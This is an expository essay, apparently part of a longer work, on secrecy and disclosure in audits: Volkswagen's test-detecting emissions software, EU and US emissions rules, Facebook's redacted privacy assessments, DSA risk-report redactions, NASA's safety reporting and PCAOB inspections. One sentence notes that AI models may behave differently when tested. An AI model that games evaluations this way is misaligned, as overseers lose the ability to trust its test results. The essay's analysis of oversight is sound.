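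Thompson and colleagues had ruled out several innocent explanations. None of the cars showed a fault code. Cold engines emit more NOx, but the team had warmed the engines up before the road tests. The BMW's results showed that a diesel could meet the limit in ordinary traffic. The Passat averaged six times the limit on the long drive, but its emissions fell below the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed. The researchers warned that three cars were too few to draw conclusions about other models.

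The team could test Volkswagen's cars without the company's source code or consent because the cars were already on sale. A company gains little from limiting access when the public has its product and outsiders can measure the harm. The researchers needed a good laboratory for the comparison, which a regulator supplied. Their measurements could not show why the cars behaved so differently on the road.

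### Sixteen months to an admission

CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen to explain the high emissions. The company blamed technical problems and unusual driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began a voluntary recall to update the software. CARB tested repaired cars in May 2015 and found that they still emitted too much. The two regulators then refused to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company gave an adequate explanation. On 3 September 2015, Volkswagen engineers admitted to CARB that the cars had a defeat device.

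The EPA made the case public on 18 September. About 500,000 cars in the United States had the software, and Volkswagen acknowledged that some 11 million cars worldwide had similar software. The company pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States in 2017. In May 2025 a German court convicted four of its former managers and engineers of fraud.

A $69,000 study had found the discrepancy, but the manufacturer explained it only when regulators threatened to withhold approval. In Europe, a private group with those measurements would have had to persuade the same authority that had approved the car.

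### What the software did

*How They Did It*, a 2017 paper by Contag, Li and colleagues, analyzed the device in detail. The researchers worked from copies of the software in the car's engine control unit, some of which came from Volkswagen's website for repair shops. They also used technical manuals that car-tuning enthusiasts had traded online. The manuals carried a copyright notice from Bosch, which supplied the control unit. The researchers could not be certain that the manuals were authentic, but confirmed that key parts matched the software.

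The manual called Volkswagen's test detector the "acoustic condition", as though it had to do with noise. One version of its diagram is on page 3,102 of an 8,771-page document. It worked in three steps:

1. As the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperatures of the fuel, oil and coolant. If they were in the range expected in a test, which they usually were, the car started in its clean mode.
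2. The software then compared the distance driven with the time elapsed, using as many as ten profiles, several of which closely matched official test cycles.
3. Once the car had departed from every profile, the software switched to settings for normal driving, which could reduce exhaust gas recirculation and let out more NOx.

Some versions from December 2014 also monitored the steering wheel. A driver hardly steers on rollers, so turning the wheel more than 20 degrees for over a second helped rule out a test. Volkswagen released those versions while CARB was already investigating it.

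Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for this kind of device automatically. It successfully analysed 924 copies of Volkswagen software, averaging less than two minutes each, and found a potential defeat device in 406. In 333 of these, at least one test profile was active. The program could recognise only designs that compared time with distance, so it would have missed simpler ones, such as the one the researchers found by hand in the Fiat 500X. That car cleaned its NOx trap less often after 26 minutes and 40 seconds, and the European test cycle lasted about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had stated that its diesels had no mechanism to detect a laboratory test, but a car with a timer can pass the test without one.

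The researchers found strong evidence that Bosch created both devices and that the carmakers switched them on. Documents describing the cheat had therefore circulated outside Volkswagen for years, among people interested mainly in engine power.

Publishing the code and manuals might have exposed Volkswagen earlier, but someone with no reason for suspicion would have had to recognise a misnamed function among thousands of pages. Finding out that something is wrong takes less effort with a road test. Investigators can then use the code to determine whether the cause was deliberate and which other models share it.

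### Copyright and the right to look

Copyright was another obstacle to examining car software. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to bypass digital locks on copyrighted works, though the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2015 the EFF and others sought exemptions so that owners could repair or modify their cars' software and researchers could examine it.

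The EPA opposed both proposals in a letter that the U.S. Copyright Office dates to 17 July 2015. Techdirt's *EPA Sides With GM In Telling Copyright Office That Copyright Should Stop* reported that the agency feared they would "slow or reverse gains made under the Clean Air Act". The EPA worried that owners would alter their engines for more power and cause more pollution. At the time, it was still waiting for Volkswagen to explain its cars' emissions.

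The EPA's worry had some basis. In 2020 it estimated that people had removed the emission controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickup trucks over about a decade. But much of this happened while the copyright restrictions were in force, and the Clean Air Act already prohibited such tampering. Researchers can read the software without increasing a vehicle's emissions, so the EPA could have supported the exemption for research and opposed the one for modification.

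After the scandal, the EFF argued that the copyright law had shielded Volkswagen's code from investigation by watchdogs. This is a fair complaint about private researchers, who risked a lawsuit if they broke the locks. It explains much less well why regulators missed the device, because the law exempts authorised government investigations. There is also no sign that a researcher suspected Volkswagen before 2014 and held back for fear of being sued.

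The Librarian granted versions of both exemptions in October 2015, though most of the changes took effect only a year later. The repair exemption did not cover work done on an owner's behalf, according to CollisionWeek's *Auto Care Association Calls on Copyright Office to Clarify Consumer Ownership* (2016). A 2018 rule removed that restriction. An audit regime that relies on outside testers should give them permission to examine software directly, so they do not depend on an exemption that needs renewing every three years.

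### Europe's defence of engine protection

Volkswagen took a different position in Europe. Two of its representatives told a British parliamentary committee that exhaust gas recirculation was not part of the emission control system in most of the affected cars. If so, software that weakened it during normal driving could not be a defeat device. But Muncrief and colleagues pointed out that recirculation was the main way those cars controlled NOx. One of the two representatives, the engineer Oliver Schmidt, later received a seven-year prison sentence in the United States for his part in the fraud.

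Other makers relied on the exception for protecting the engine. Renault told the French government that it reduced recirculation when the outside temperature was below 17°C or above 35°C. Paris is colder than 17°C about 83% of the time, so the exception would apply to most driving there. Muncrief and colleagues also found the engineering argument hard to follow, since a warm engine runs at around 90°C whatever the weather.

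After the Volkswagen scandal broke, the British, French and German governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. About 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, according to an article from the University of Michigan, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. The makers said their software was legal.

The EU's Court of Justice rejected the main defences. In December 2020 it held that exhaust gas recirculation is part of the emission control system, and that software which improves a car's emission control during a test is a defeat device. It also held that the exception for engine protection covers sudden damage, not gradual wear. In July 2022 it added that the exception can't justify a device that would operate for most of the year. In August 2025 it ruled that official approval does not by itself free a maker from liability to its customers.

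After the scandal, Germany's vehicle authority, the KBA, approved a Volkswagen software update that removed the test detector but still reduced recirculation at ordinary outdoor temperatures. The environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe sued, and in 2022 the Court of Justice confirmed that such groups can challenge approvals. The administrative court in Schleswig ruled against the KBA's approval the following year. The group also had to sue for the KBA's files on the Volkswagen recall after receiving heavily redacted copies, and in 2018 the same court ordered the KBA to release them.

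### A fuller file that nobody could read

In 2016 the EU began requiring makers to document every "auxiliary emission strategy", its term for software that changes the normal emission controls in particular conditions. Regulation 2016/646 gave the approval authorities much more information, but required it to "remain strictly confidential". *Commission Regulation (EU) No 582/2011* had already used that phrase for lorries, but it also provided a second, shorter file for interested parties who asked.

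Défense Terre's *Transparency of Data in the Regulation of Vehicle Emissions* (2017), a legal analysis for the ICCT, warned that the secrecy clause could undermine the whole system for enforcing emissions limits. The European Commission removed the clause in 2018. Its *Note on Access to Information on Emissions* explained that automatically refusing access could breach the public's right to environmental information, because the law requires officials to weigh the interests in each case.

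The same note gave officials a reason to keep refusing to release the makers' files. European law does not let them withhold information on emissions into the environment on commercial grounds. The Commission argued that the files fell outside this rule because they described how the controls worked, not the exhaust emissions. But the files also cover the effect of each change on real-world emissions, according to ClientEarth's *European Commission legal analysis on the obligation to disclose to the public* (2020). An authority could publish those effects and redact the details of the control software.

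A draft of the detailed rules for Euro 7, the EU's latest emissions standard, would again make the full file strictly confidential (European Commission, *Annexes to the Commission Implementing Regulation*, 2025). Recognised outside testers could request a shorter file listing each strategy, what activates it and how much it increases emissions. The car would also have to signal, through its standard diagnostic socket, when such a strategy was running. This would give testers most of what they need without the underlying code. But one paragraph of the draft allows the maker to keep the full file, although another requires the authority to hold it for at least ten years. If the company has the only complete copy, the regulator will have trouble proving later what the company disclosed.

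### Fraud, a predictable test and lenient authorities

The 2016 secrecy clause can't have caused a fraud that came to light in 2015. The older practice of keeping makers' explanations private did not hide Volkswagen's test-detecting software either, because the company had not declared it. The United States required fuller disclosure, and Volkswagen left the software off its list, but the American rule made that omission an offence. When the EPA accused Volkswagen over its larger engines in November 2015, the company at first denied using a defeat device but admitted that it had not declared the software.

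The fraud worked because the test was predictable. The two Volkswagens also passed in CARB's laboratory, which the company did not pay, and any honest tester who ran only the standard cycle would have approved them. Payment by the makers therefore explains less than one might expect. Dependence on fees probably mattered more in discouraging testers and national authorities from trying other tests.

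European authorities had good reason to search for defeat devices, but none did before the American case. The European Parliament's committee of inquiry reported in 2017 that the Commission and national governments had known for about a decade that diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission's own researchers had warned in 2013 that modern cars could detect a test. The committee found maladministration by both the Commission and the member states.

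Outsiders had published strong evidence too. In October 2014, the ICCT reported that 15 diesel cars, driven on 97 trips, emitted on average about seven times the European limit for NOx (ICCT, 2014). Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data belonged to the Commission's working group on road testing. Officials already had these results, so more disclosure would have added little to what they knew, although it might have increased public pressure on them to act.

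Secrecy was more to blame for how long the engine-protection claims survived. Makers had to tell the authorities how recirculation worked in the cold, so at least some of the relevant facts were probably on file. If the authorities had published them, engineers and environmental groups could have disputed the temperature limits years before the Court of Justice ruled on them. But the authorities could have disputed the limits themselves, and their leniency was the larger failure.

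### Road tests and outside checkers

Since September 2017, new models in Europe have had to pass a road test with portable equipment as well as the laboratory test. At first the rules allowed NOx emissions on the road to reach 2.1 times the laboratory limit. The route and traffic vary, which makes cheating harder, but the rules still set limits on conditions such as temperature and altitude.

Regulation 2018/858, in force since September 2020, added checks on cars after approval. National authorities must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered in the previous year. The Commission can run its own tests, order recalls and fine makers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Recognised third parties can also test cars. The regulation also lets approval authorities and their technical services see any software they consider necessary. Makers can still pay the firms that test their cars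 for approval.

The US Clean Air Act has a useful rule that bars companies from claiming confidentiality for emission data, a term that the EPA interprets broadly, according to Défense Terre. The rule prevents a maker from hiding a bad result, but in Volkswagen's case it could only have led to the release of excellent figures from a rigged test. Regulators therefore also need independent road measurements.

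Outside testers can have interests of their own. After Volkswagen was exposed, Besch, Chalagalla and Carder tested five Fiat Chrysler diesels on the road and in the laboratory for *On-Road and Chassis Dynamometer Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Passenger Cars*. According to Automotive Testing Technology International, the company complained that a law firm suing it appeared to have commissioned the work, and that the university would not discuss its methods or share its data. In January 2017 the EPA accused Fiat Chrysler of failing to declare at least eight pieces of emissions software in the same line of engines. The tests were worth doing, but the complaint about undisclosed methods was reasonable. A regime that recognises outside testers should require them to name their funders and publish enough detail for others to repeat the test.

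Testers also need to keep some secrets from the maker. A car might detect a road test from extra pressure at the exhaust pipe, a data recorder plugged into its diagnostic socket, or equipment behind it that sets off the parking sensors. The Euro 7 draft lists these signs and advises authorities to vary their checks unpredictably. The same precaution makes sense for AI models that behave differently when tested. ICCT's *Catching defeat devices* gives a seven-step method for finding suspicious changes by testing the vehicle, without access to its code.

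Under the final rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), authorities are to use a variety of tests to look for changes in emission control that the maker did not document. The rules apply to new types of car from 29 November 2026 and to all new cars from 29 November 2027, while small makers have until July 2030.

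## Publishing an audit report with parts removed: online platforms

Outsiders depend much more on what a company and its auditors publish when they study an online platform than when they study a car. Anyone can buy a car and measure its exhaust, but a platform's users can't see where the company sends their data or how its software chooses what other people watch. In both the United States and the European Union, platforms can have passages removed from published audit reports, although the rules differ.

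### Facebook's clean assessments

In 2011 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, accused Facebook of telling users they could keep their information private and then sharing it. Facebook settled without admitting that it had broken the law. The final order, issued in 2012, required the company to run a privacy programme and have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments.

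For the first assessment, a PwC team of 13 spent 15 weeks at Facebook's headquarters and held more than 65 meetings, according to Facebook (2013). PwC gave its opinion on "Management's Assertion", a statement by Facebook's managers that the programme worked according to criteria they had written themselves. Facebook (2015) later told the FTC that the programme consisted of nine assertions supported by 61 controls. PwC interviewed staff, watched procedures and inspected evidence that the controls operated, but it did not judge whether Facebook obeyed privacy laws.

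Gray (2018), in *Understanding and Improving Privacy “Audits” under FTC Orders*, argued that this kind of assessment rarely finds what a company has overlooked. In Gray's example, an assessor confirms that the company has a strong password policy, whereas a tester tries to set a weak password and sees whether the system accepts it.

Facebook had a large blind spot of this kind. Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, built a quiz app that nearly 300,000 people used, and Facebook let the app collect data about those users and their friends. Kogan passed the data, which covered as many as 87 million people, to Cambridge Analytica, a consulting firm that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

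According to EPIC, a privacy campaign group, Kogan's app collected the data during the period covered by PwC's 2015 assessment, and Facebook found out during the period covered by the 2017 one. PwC concluded both times that Facebook's controls were effective. It noted in both assessments that Facebook required app developers to agree to its policies. The FTC later alleged that Facebook had generally done little more than that before giving developers access to users' data.

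### What the black pages hid

Facebook gave the FTC two versions of the 2013 assessment, one complete and one with what it called trade secrets removed. It argued that the removed details could help hackers find weaknesses and let competitors copy its methods or PwC's tests. The copy that the FTC released includes Facebook's description of its programme and PwC's favourable opinion, but most of PwC's account of its own approach is blacked out. A passage directly after the opinion is also missing. Facebook said in its covering letter that the assessment identified areas for improvement, but readers can't tell whether that passage described them.

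More than half of the 2017 assessment's 54 pages were completely redacted in the copy on the FTC's website, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). The newspaper could not tell from that copy whether Facebook had told PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

Facebook assured the public that the redacted part of the first assessment did not alter the findings, according to IAPP's *Will public release of privacy audits be the wave of the future*. A redaction statement should include this assurance, but here it came from the company that wanted the redactions. Readers would have had more reason to believe it from PwC, though PwC also had an interest in keeping its methods private.

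Secrecy probably did little to cause the failure. The FTC had the complete assessments, and in 2015 and 2017 its staff questioned how far PwC had examined the companies Facebook bought. The staff sent their questions to Facebook. PwC addressed its answers to Facebook, which it called "our client" in 2015, and Facebook passed them on to the FTC. PwC offered to speak to the FTC directly, but EPIC found that the agency accepted the letters without further inquiry.

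Publishing more of the audit report might have helped privacy groups, which had been complaining about Facebook since 2009, see how little the company checked developers. But PwC would still have used Facebook's criteria, and it may never have heard of Cambridge Analytica.

### A stricter order with the details still redacted

In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the 2012 order. The FTC (2019) announced that, under the new terms, the assessor must gather evidence independently and must not rely primarily on management's statements. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook must also notify the assessor and the FTC within 30 days of discovering that an incident has compromised the data of 500 or more users, a rule that would have required it to tell PwC about Cambridge Analytica.

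The new assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, reported in July 2021 that the privacy programme had "gaps and weaknesses" and needed substantial additional work. The FTC said the problems posed substantial risks to the public. Facebook, by then renamed Meta, replied that it had spent vast resources on an industry-leading programme. Further details were blacked out in the FTC's public filing, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

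The more critical assessment was therefore not much more open than the other. A different firm carried it out, after a scandal had made people wary, so the new rules may not be the only reason it was more critical. Still, the comparison suggests that the assessor's instructions mattered more than the redactions.

### Europe's yearly cycle

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) covers many more kinds of harm. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, and again before launching a feature likely to affect those risks. According to Peers (2026), the risks include illegal content and harm to human rights, elections, public security, public health and children.

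The company must then reduce the risks it has found. At least once a year it must pay an independent organisation to audit its compliance with the Act. The auditor gives an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and must explain if it could not examine something. The Act bars fees that depend on the result and restricts the other work an auditor may do for the company, but the company still chooses its auditor. If the auditor recommends changes, the company must publish a response.

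Regulators receive each report soon after the company completes it. The public may wait longer, because the company has up to three months after receiving the audit report to publish the audit, its response, the risk assessment and the measures it has taken. The first audits of the first 19 services were due around the end of August 2024, a year after the duties began. Most of the risk assessments these services published that November were already more than a year old.

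### What Article 42(5) lets a platform remove

Article 42(5) of the Act lets a company remove information from the published reports if it considers that publication might cause any of four kinds of harm. The examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Ground for removal | A passage it could fairly cover | A passage it should not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information of the company or its users | Plans for an unreleased product | A finding that an existing feature harms children |
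| Causing significant vulnerabilities in the service's security | An unrepaired flaw that lets outsiders take over accounts | The fact that nobody tested for such flaws |
| Undermining public security | The signals staff use to detect terrorist recruitment | Officials' complaints about slow removal of threats |
| Harming users | Search terms that lead to images of child abuse | The number of users who reported such images |

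"Might" is a low threshold, and the company is the first to apply it. If it removes anything, it must send the complete reports to the Commission and to its national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. The regulators can then check the missing passages against those reasons. The Act does not require the company to publish its reasons, so a reader who suspects that it removed too much has no specific argument to respond to.

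European Commission guidance makes the exception much narrower. Information counts as confidential only if few people know it, disclosure could cause serious harm, and the interest at stake deserves protection when weighed against the public interest in publication. This is stricter than the US *Argus Leader* test, which doesn't require a company to show harm. The company must justify each redaction separately and can't claim that a whole risk assessment is confidential. The Commission may treat a redaction it finds unjustified as a breach of the Act.

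The guidance also tells companies to mark what they remove, for example with black boxes, because readers can't notice an unmarked deletion. But it allows them to paraphrase confidential text where absolutely necessary, and doesn't expressly require them to label the new wording. Readers could then mistake a vague paraphrase for the original text. Marking paraphrases as clearly as deletions would be a simple remedy.

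The European Medicines Agency rules on redactions before it publishes a drug company's report, whereas a platform publishes its own redacted version and the regulator may object later. Publishing first avoids a queue of reports awaiting approval, but an unjustified redaction stays in place unless an official finds time to challenge it. The Act doesn't require the auditor to say whether the removed passages mattered to its conclusions, although the auditor has read the full report and could do so with little extra work.

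### Few redactions, and little detail

Albert (2024), in *DSA risk assessment reports*, found that 19 of the 25 designated services published risk assessments between 22 November and 4 December 2024, and that only TikTok and X had visibly blacked out text. Campaigners had expected these first published reports to be heavily redacted. Reports from the main social networks were about 90 pages long, though LinkedIn's had fewer than 40 pages and Snapchat's more than 200.

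The companies may have decided to be open. Campaigners suggested instead that the reports were too vague to contain much worth hiding. They complained that the companies wrote mostly about removing harmful posts and neglected the risks of profiling users and of choosing content to keep them engaged. Amnesty's technology team said that TikTok, in its report, largely failed to acknowledge the health risks of the platform's design. Amnesty and two partners had found that TikTok's recommendations could push vulnerable users towards content about self-harm. Outsiders can't check whether the redacted passages in TikTok's report discussed this.

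Albert also suggested that some companies may have removed text without marking it. Regulators hold the complete versions, so they could check by comparing them with the published ones.

If the complete reports are vague too, companies may now be keeping information secret by not writing it down. X's first report offers some support for this. The Commission read the complete version and about three months later opened an investigation, partly because it suspected that X had not assessed certain risks diligently. If the complete assessment was inadequate, publishing the redacted text would not fix it. A drug company can similarly avoid the medicines agency's review by leaving secrets out of its trial reports.

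But a company that writes vaguely is not necessarily avoiding publicity. If it were worried only about the public, it could write a frank report for the regulator and redact the published copy. If it writes vaguely for both, it may be more afraid of giving the regulator evidence, or it may not have done the work. American experience also suggests that a report can be both vague and heavily redacted. The privacy assessments that Google obtained under a similar FTC order tested only seven points, which Gray considered too vague or repetitive to mean much, and these too were heavily redacted for the public.

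Finding out which explanation is right would require comparing the reports with the companies' internal research, which an auditor is well placed to do. The auditor could read a company's own studies of each risk and state publicly whether the report leaves out any finding that would change its conclusions. Regulators could also specify what a report must contain, such as how the company measured a risk, what it found, and whether its remedy reduced the harm. A missing answer would then be as easy to see as a redacted passage, and harder to defend on grounds of confidentiality.

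### A journalist asks for X's report

X sent the European Commission its first risk assessment on 14 September 2023. Twelve days later, a journalist asked the Commission for a copy under the EU's law on access to documents. The Commission refused, as the European Ombudsman describes in its *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access*.

In November 2023 the Commission refused the journalist's request for the report, citing the need to protect X's commercial interests. The journalist asked it to reconsider, and in June 2024 it refused again, adding that disclosure could harm the investigation of X that it had since opened. It relied on a general presumption that disclosing such documents would do harm, and did not examine the report passage by passage. EU courts have accepted that presumption for files on mergers and state aid.

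The Commission argued that companies would cooperate less if it released information they had sent in confidence. It later added that public reactions to the report could interfere with the auditors' work. But X had to publish this report anyway, unlike evidence such as an informant's statement, which a regulator has good reason to keep secret during an investigation.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, based her answer on that difference. The Act requires publication whether or not an investigation is under way, so a company can't expect the whole report to remain secret. The Act also lets companies publish before the audit ends. By November 2025 several services had apparently published their latest risk assessments this early, which makes it harder to believe that early publication disrupts an audit.

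X published a redacted version on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed and more than 14 months after the Commission received the report. The journalist objected that key parts were missing. In November 2025 the Ombudsman recommended that the Commission examine the report individually, including the passages X had removed, and release as much as possible.

The Commission rejected the recommendation and described the public's interest in checking whether platforms obey the Act as a private interest. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give public access* (2026) closed the case on 7 May 2026 with a finding of maladministration. The Ombudsman has no power to order disclosure, so the journalist did not get the missing passages.

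The Commission's defence also raises doubts about its supervision of redactions. In March 2025 it told the European Ombudsman that it assesses redactions and the reasons companies give for them. In its final reply it said it had not contested X's redactions. It also objected that if X did not respond to a consultation, the Commission would have to judge highly sensitive information itself and risk a lawsuit. But Article 42(5) is of little use unless the regulator is willing to make such judgements. If the Commission did assess X's redactions, it never shared its reasoning, so the Ombudsman could not review it.

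The Ombudsman thought disclosure was unlikely to damage cooperation because the Act obliges platforms to supply information and lets the Commission fine those that refuse. This is a good argument when a company threatens to send nothing, but a weaker one when it sends 90 unhelpful pages.

### Trade secrets and researchers' access to data

Besides reading the published reports, researchers vetted by a national regulator can request a platform's internal data under Article 40 of the Act to study systemic risks. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can protect the data.

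The company has 15 days to ask the regulator to change a request for data. It may do so only if it doesn't have the data, or if access would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide the data, or other data that would serve the same purpose. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.

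Suppose researchers want to know how often a platform recommends videos about self-harm to teenagers, and ask for its ranking formula. The company could object that the formula is a trade secret, but it would have to offer an adequate alternative, such as records of what the formula recommended. Those records might be more useful for this question. The Act's preamble also states that a company's commercial interests should not lead to the refusal of data that the research needs. A trade secret claim can therefore change the form of access without ending the study. These terms are better for researchers than those the American voting machine makers offered.

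The detailed rules for this kind of access took effect only in October 2025, more than two years after the first platforms' duties began. A separate part of Article 40 gives qualifying researchers access to data that is public on a platform, where trade secrecy is a much weaker reason to refuse. Even so, the Commission provisionally found in October 2025 that Meta and TikTok had made this access too burdensome.

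In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act, for obstructing researchers' access to public data, using blue verification marks deceptively and failing to keep a proper archive of advertisements. The European Ombudsman noted the Commission's finding that X was "effectively undermining research into several systemic risks in the European Union". The fine did not concern X's redactions or settle whether X had assessed its risks diligently.

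The Commission had acted faster against TikTok in 2024. TikTok had not assessed the risks before launching a scheme that rewarded people for using its Lite app, and it withdrew the scheme from the EU after the Commission opened proceedings. It is easier to prove that a report is missing than to show that one is too vague or that a redaction hides something the public should know.

Secrecy clearly delayed public scrutiny of X, since campaigners and researchers were ready to read the report in 2023. The Commission could still act because it had the full text. Loose rules on what companies must write, and weak enforcement so far, did more to make the published reports thin than the few passages that companies blacked out.

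## When secrecy helps an audit: aviation reports, accounting inspections and bank supervision

The redactions in Facebook's and X's published reports mainly protected the companies under examination. Some inspection regimes keep information confidential for other reasons, such as encouraging pilots to admit mistakes or giving a bank time to repair a weakness before its depositors panic. These regimes provide the best evidence for confidentiality, and some warnings about how far to extend it.

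### Why pilots report their own mistakes

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its way into Dulles Airport in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts.

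In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American flying and can suspend a pilot's licence, set up a scheme for reporting incidents and offered to waive penalties for most people who used it. After six months it had received no reports, according to *Secret is safe*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The airline pilots' union told the FAA that the reports could not go to the FAA itself.

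NASA, which does aviation research but has no power to punish pilots, took over aviation safety reporting in April 1976. In its first quarter, the new Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 alerts about possible hazards, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the programme. The FAA and others replied to 108 of the alerts and were taking action on 70.

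Suppose a pilot descends too far because two radio instructions sounded alike. A report of the incident goes through these steps:

1. The pilot sends NASA a form with a detachable strip that gives the pilot's name and contact details.
2. Staff check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. Those reports get no protection, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the name attached.
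3. Analysts read the report and may telephone the pilot for details. They may not have a continuing job with the FAA or an airline, according to NASA.
4. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the pilot, without keeping a copy. Analysts also delete the names of other people and companies from the report.
5. If the hazard is urgent, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it. It also puts a selection of reports in a public database and prints extracts in a newsletter.

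FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes two protections for a pilot who files a report. First, the FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, for enforcement. Second, if the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation but will not impose a fine or suspension, as long as the pilot reported within 10 days, the violation was accidental, and the pilot had no other violation in the past five years. Crimes, accidents and signs of incompetence don't qualify.

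Reynard, who directed the programme, thought a reporting system might succeed without the waiver of penalties but called the ban on using reports "essential" in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The history supports this. The FAA's own scheme offered a waiver and failed. In 1979 the FAA narrowed the waiver for NASA's scheme, and the reports kept coming. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 a month. AOPA found that about 42% of reports don't involve a broken rule, so many people report with no penalty to escape. The comparison between the two schemes isn't perfect, because an FAA official also pushed for stronger incentives during the change. But the main difference was that pilots no longer had to report their mistakes to the agency that could ground them.

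Removing the pilot's name seldom hides the danger, which usually lies in a runway, a procedure or a piece of equipment. Published reports often name the airport, runway and aircraft model, according to a congressional letter described in the Las Vegas Sun's *Air Safety Details Held Up*. Of the 36 alerts NASA sent in February 2026, 13 concerned airports and eight air traffic control. By contrast, when the US drug regulator blacked out the names of medicines in its factory reports, it removed the information patients and hospitals needed.

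The system still has drawbacks. Because NASA also deletes company names, passengers can't use the reports to compare airlines. Only about 7% of reports appeared online in 2018. And since people choose whether to report, nobody can use the reports to work out how often a hazard occurs, a limit that NASA's own paper *ASRS* acknowledges.

### Protecting pilots and protecting airlines

NASA once extended the protection too far. It had surveyed pilots by telephone about the hazards they encountered, and in 2007 it refused to give the results to the Associated Press. SpaceNews reported that NASA wrote in its refusal letter that releasing the results could affect public confidence in the airlines and the airlines' "commercial welfare". The magazine FlightGlobal argued that NASA had fulfilled its duty to the pilots once it removed their names.

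NASA's head, Michael Griffin, disowned the letter and released part of the data on New Year's Eve, withholding some to protect pilots' identities and companies' confidential information. One pilot had written that "pilots asleep on flight deck is a problem", according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA releases partial results of pilot survey*. A promise of confidentiality to the pilots did not justify withholding data to spare the airlines embarrassment.

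Confidential reporting also does not make a regulator act. On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, found that there had been many warnings. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that since 2020 pilots had filed 85 reports with airline-run schemes about close calls there between helicopters and aeroplanes. ASRS had also received some reports. Radar data showed 348 encounters within 500 feet in about seven years.

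The FAA had access to all of this, so the main failure was its inaction. It had also rejected its own controllers' proposals to move or remove the helicopter route. At an NTSB hearing, a witness said that managers had often discouraged staff from filing reports because "it made the facility look bad" (Washington Examiner, *NTSB*).

Limits on access to data contributed. The airline that operated the jet could not see the radar data, and helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off collision warnings in airliners. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The argument that secrecy encourages candour doesn't apply to radar data, because radar records a close encounter whether or not a pilot reports it. The NTSB recommended a public database of these encounters, which would not require naming the pilots who file reports.

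### Twelve months to repair an accounting firm

Accounting inspections use secrecy to give firms a reason to improve. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors examine a selection of each firm's audits and assess the firm's quality control, including how it trains and supervises staff and finds its own mistakes.

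The board publishes its findings on individual audits without naming the clients. Its criticisms of a firm's quality control stay private for 12 months after the report, and permanently if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction in that time. Otherwise the board publishes them. On 1 September 2026, it released more of two earlier reports because the firms had missed the deadline (PCAOB, 2026).

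A firm can therefore keep its faults private only by fixing them, and the board judges the fix. This serves the public much better than a redaction that a company can make without changing anything. But if a firm meets the deadline, the public never learns what was wrong, even if the fault was serious.

The board can also take a long time to carry out the threat. In October 2011 it published such criticisms of Deloitte, the first time it had done so for one of the four largest firms. The criticisms came from a May 2008 report, so the 12 months the law gave Deloitte to make repairs had ended more than two years earlier. The law sets no deadline for the board to decide whether a firm's repairs are good enough.

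Some evidence suggests that firms have reason to fear publication. Nagy (2014), in *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation*, found that accounting firms lost market share after the board published its criticisms. Publication may not explain the whole loss, because firms that fail to fix the problems may be worse in other ways that also drive clients away. Lennox and Pittman (2010), in *Auditing the Auditors*, studied the parts of the reports that the board always publishes and found that companies did not seem to treat them as a useful signal of quality. Before 2002, firms reviewed one another and published their criticisms of quality control, so companies choosing an auditor now know less about firms' quality control than they did then.

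### The board in 2026

An attempt in Congress to abolish the PCAOB failed in 2025. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, then replaced its leadership and cut its members' pay. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired partner of Ernst & Young, one of the four largest accounting firms (Ho (2026), in *PCAOB Welcomes New Chair, Board Members Amid Historic Pay Cuts*). In November 2026 the board approved a five-year plan and a budget of $350 million for 2027, which still needed the SEC's approval (Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

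The draft of that plan, the PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026), proposed focusing inspections on firms' quality control systems. This may be a sensible way to find the causes of bad audits, but the 12-month rule keeps criticisms of quality control private. The public could therefore see less of what inspectors find unless the board changes how it reports.

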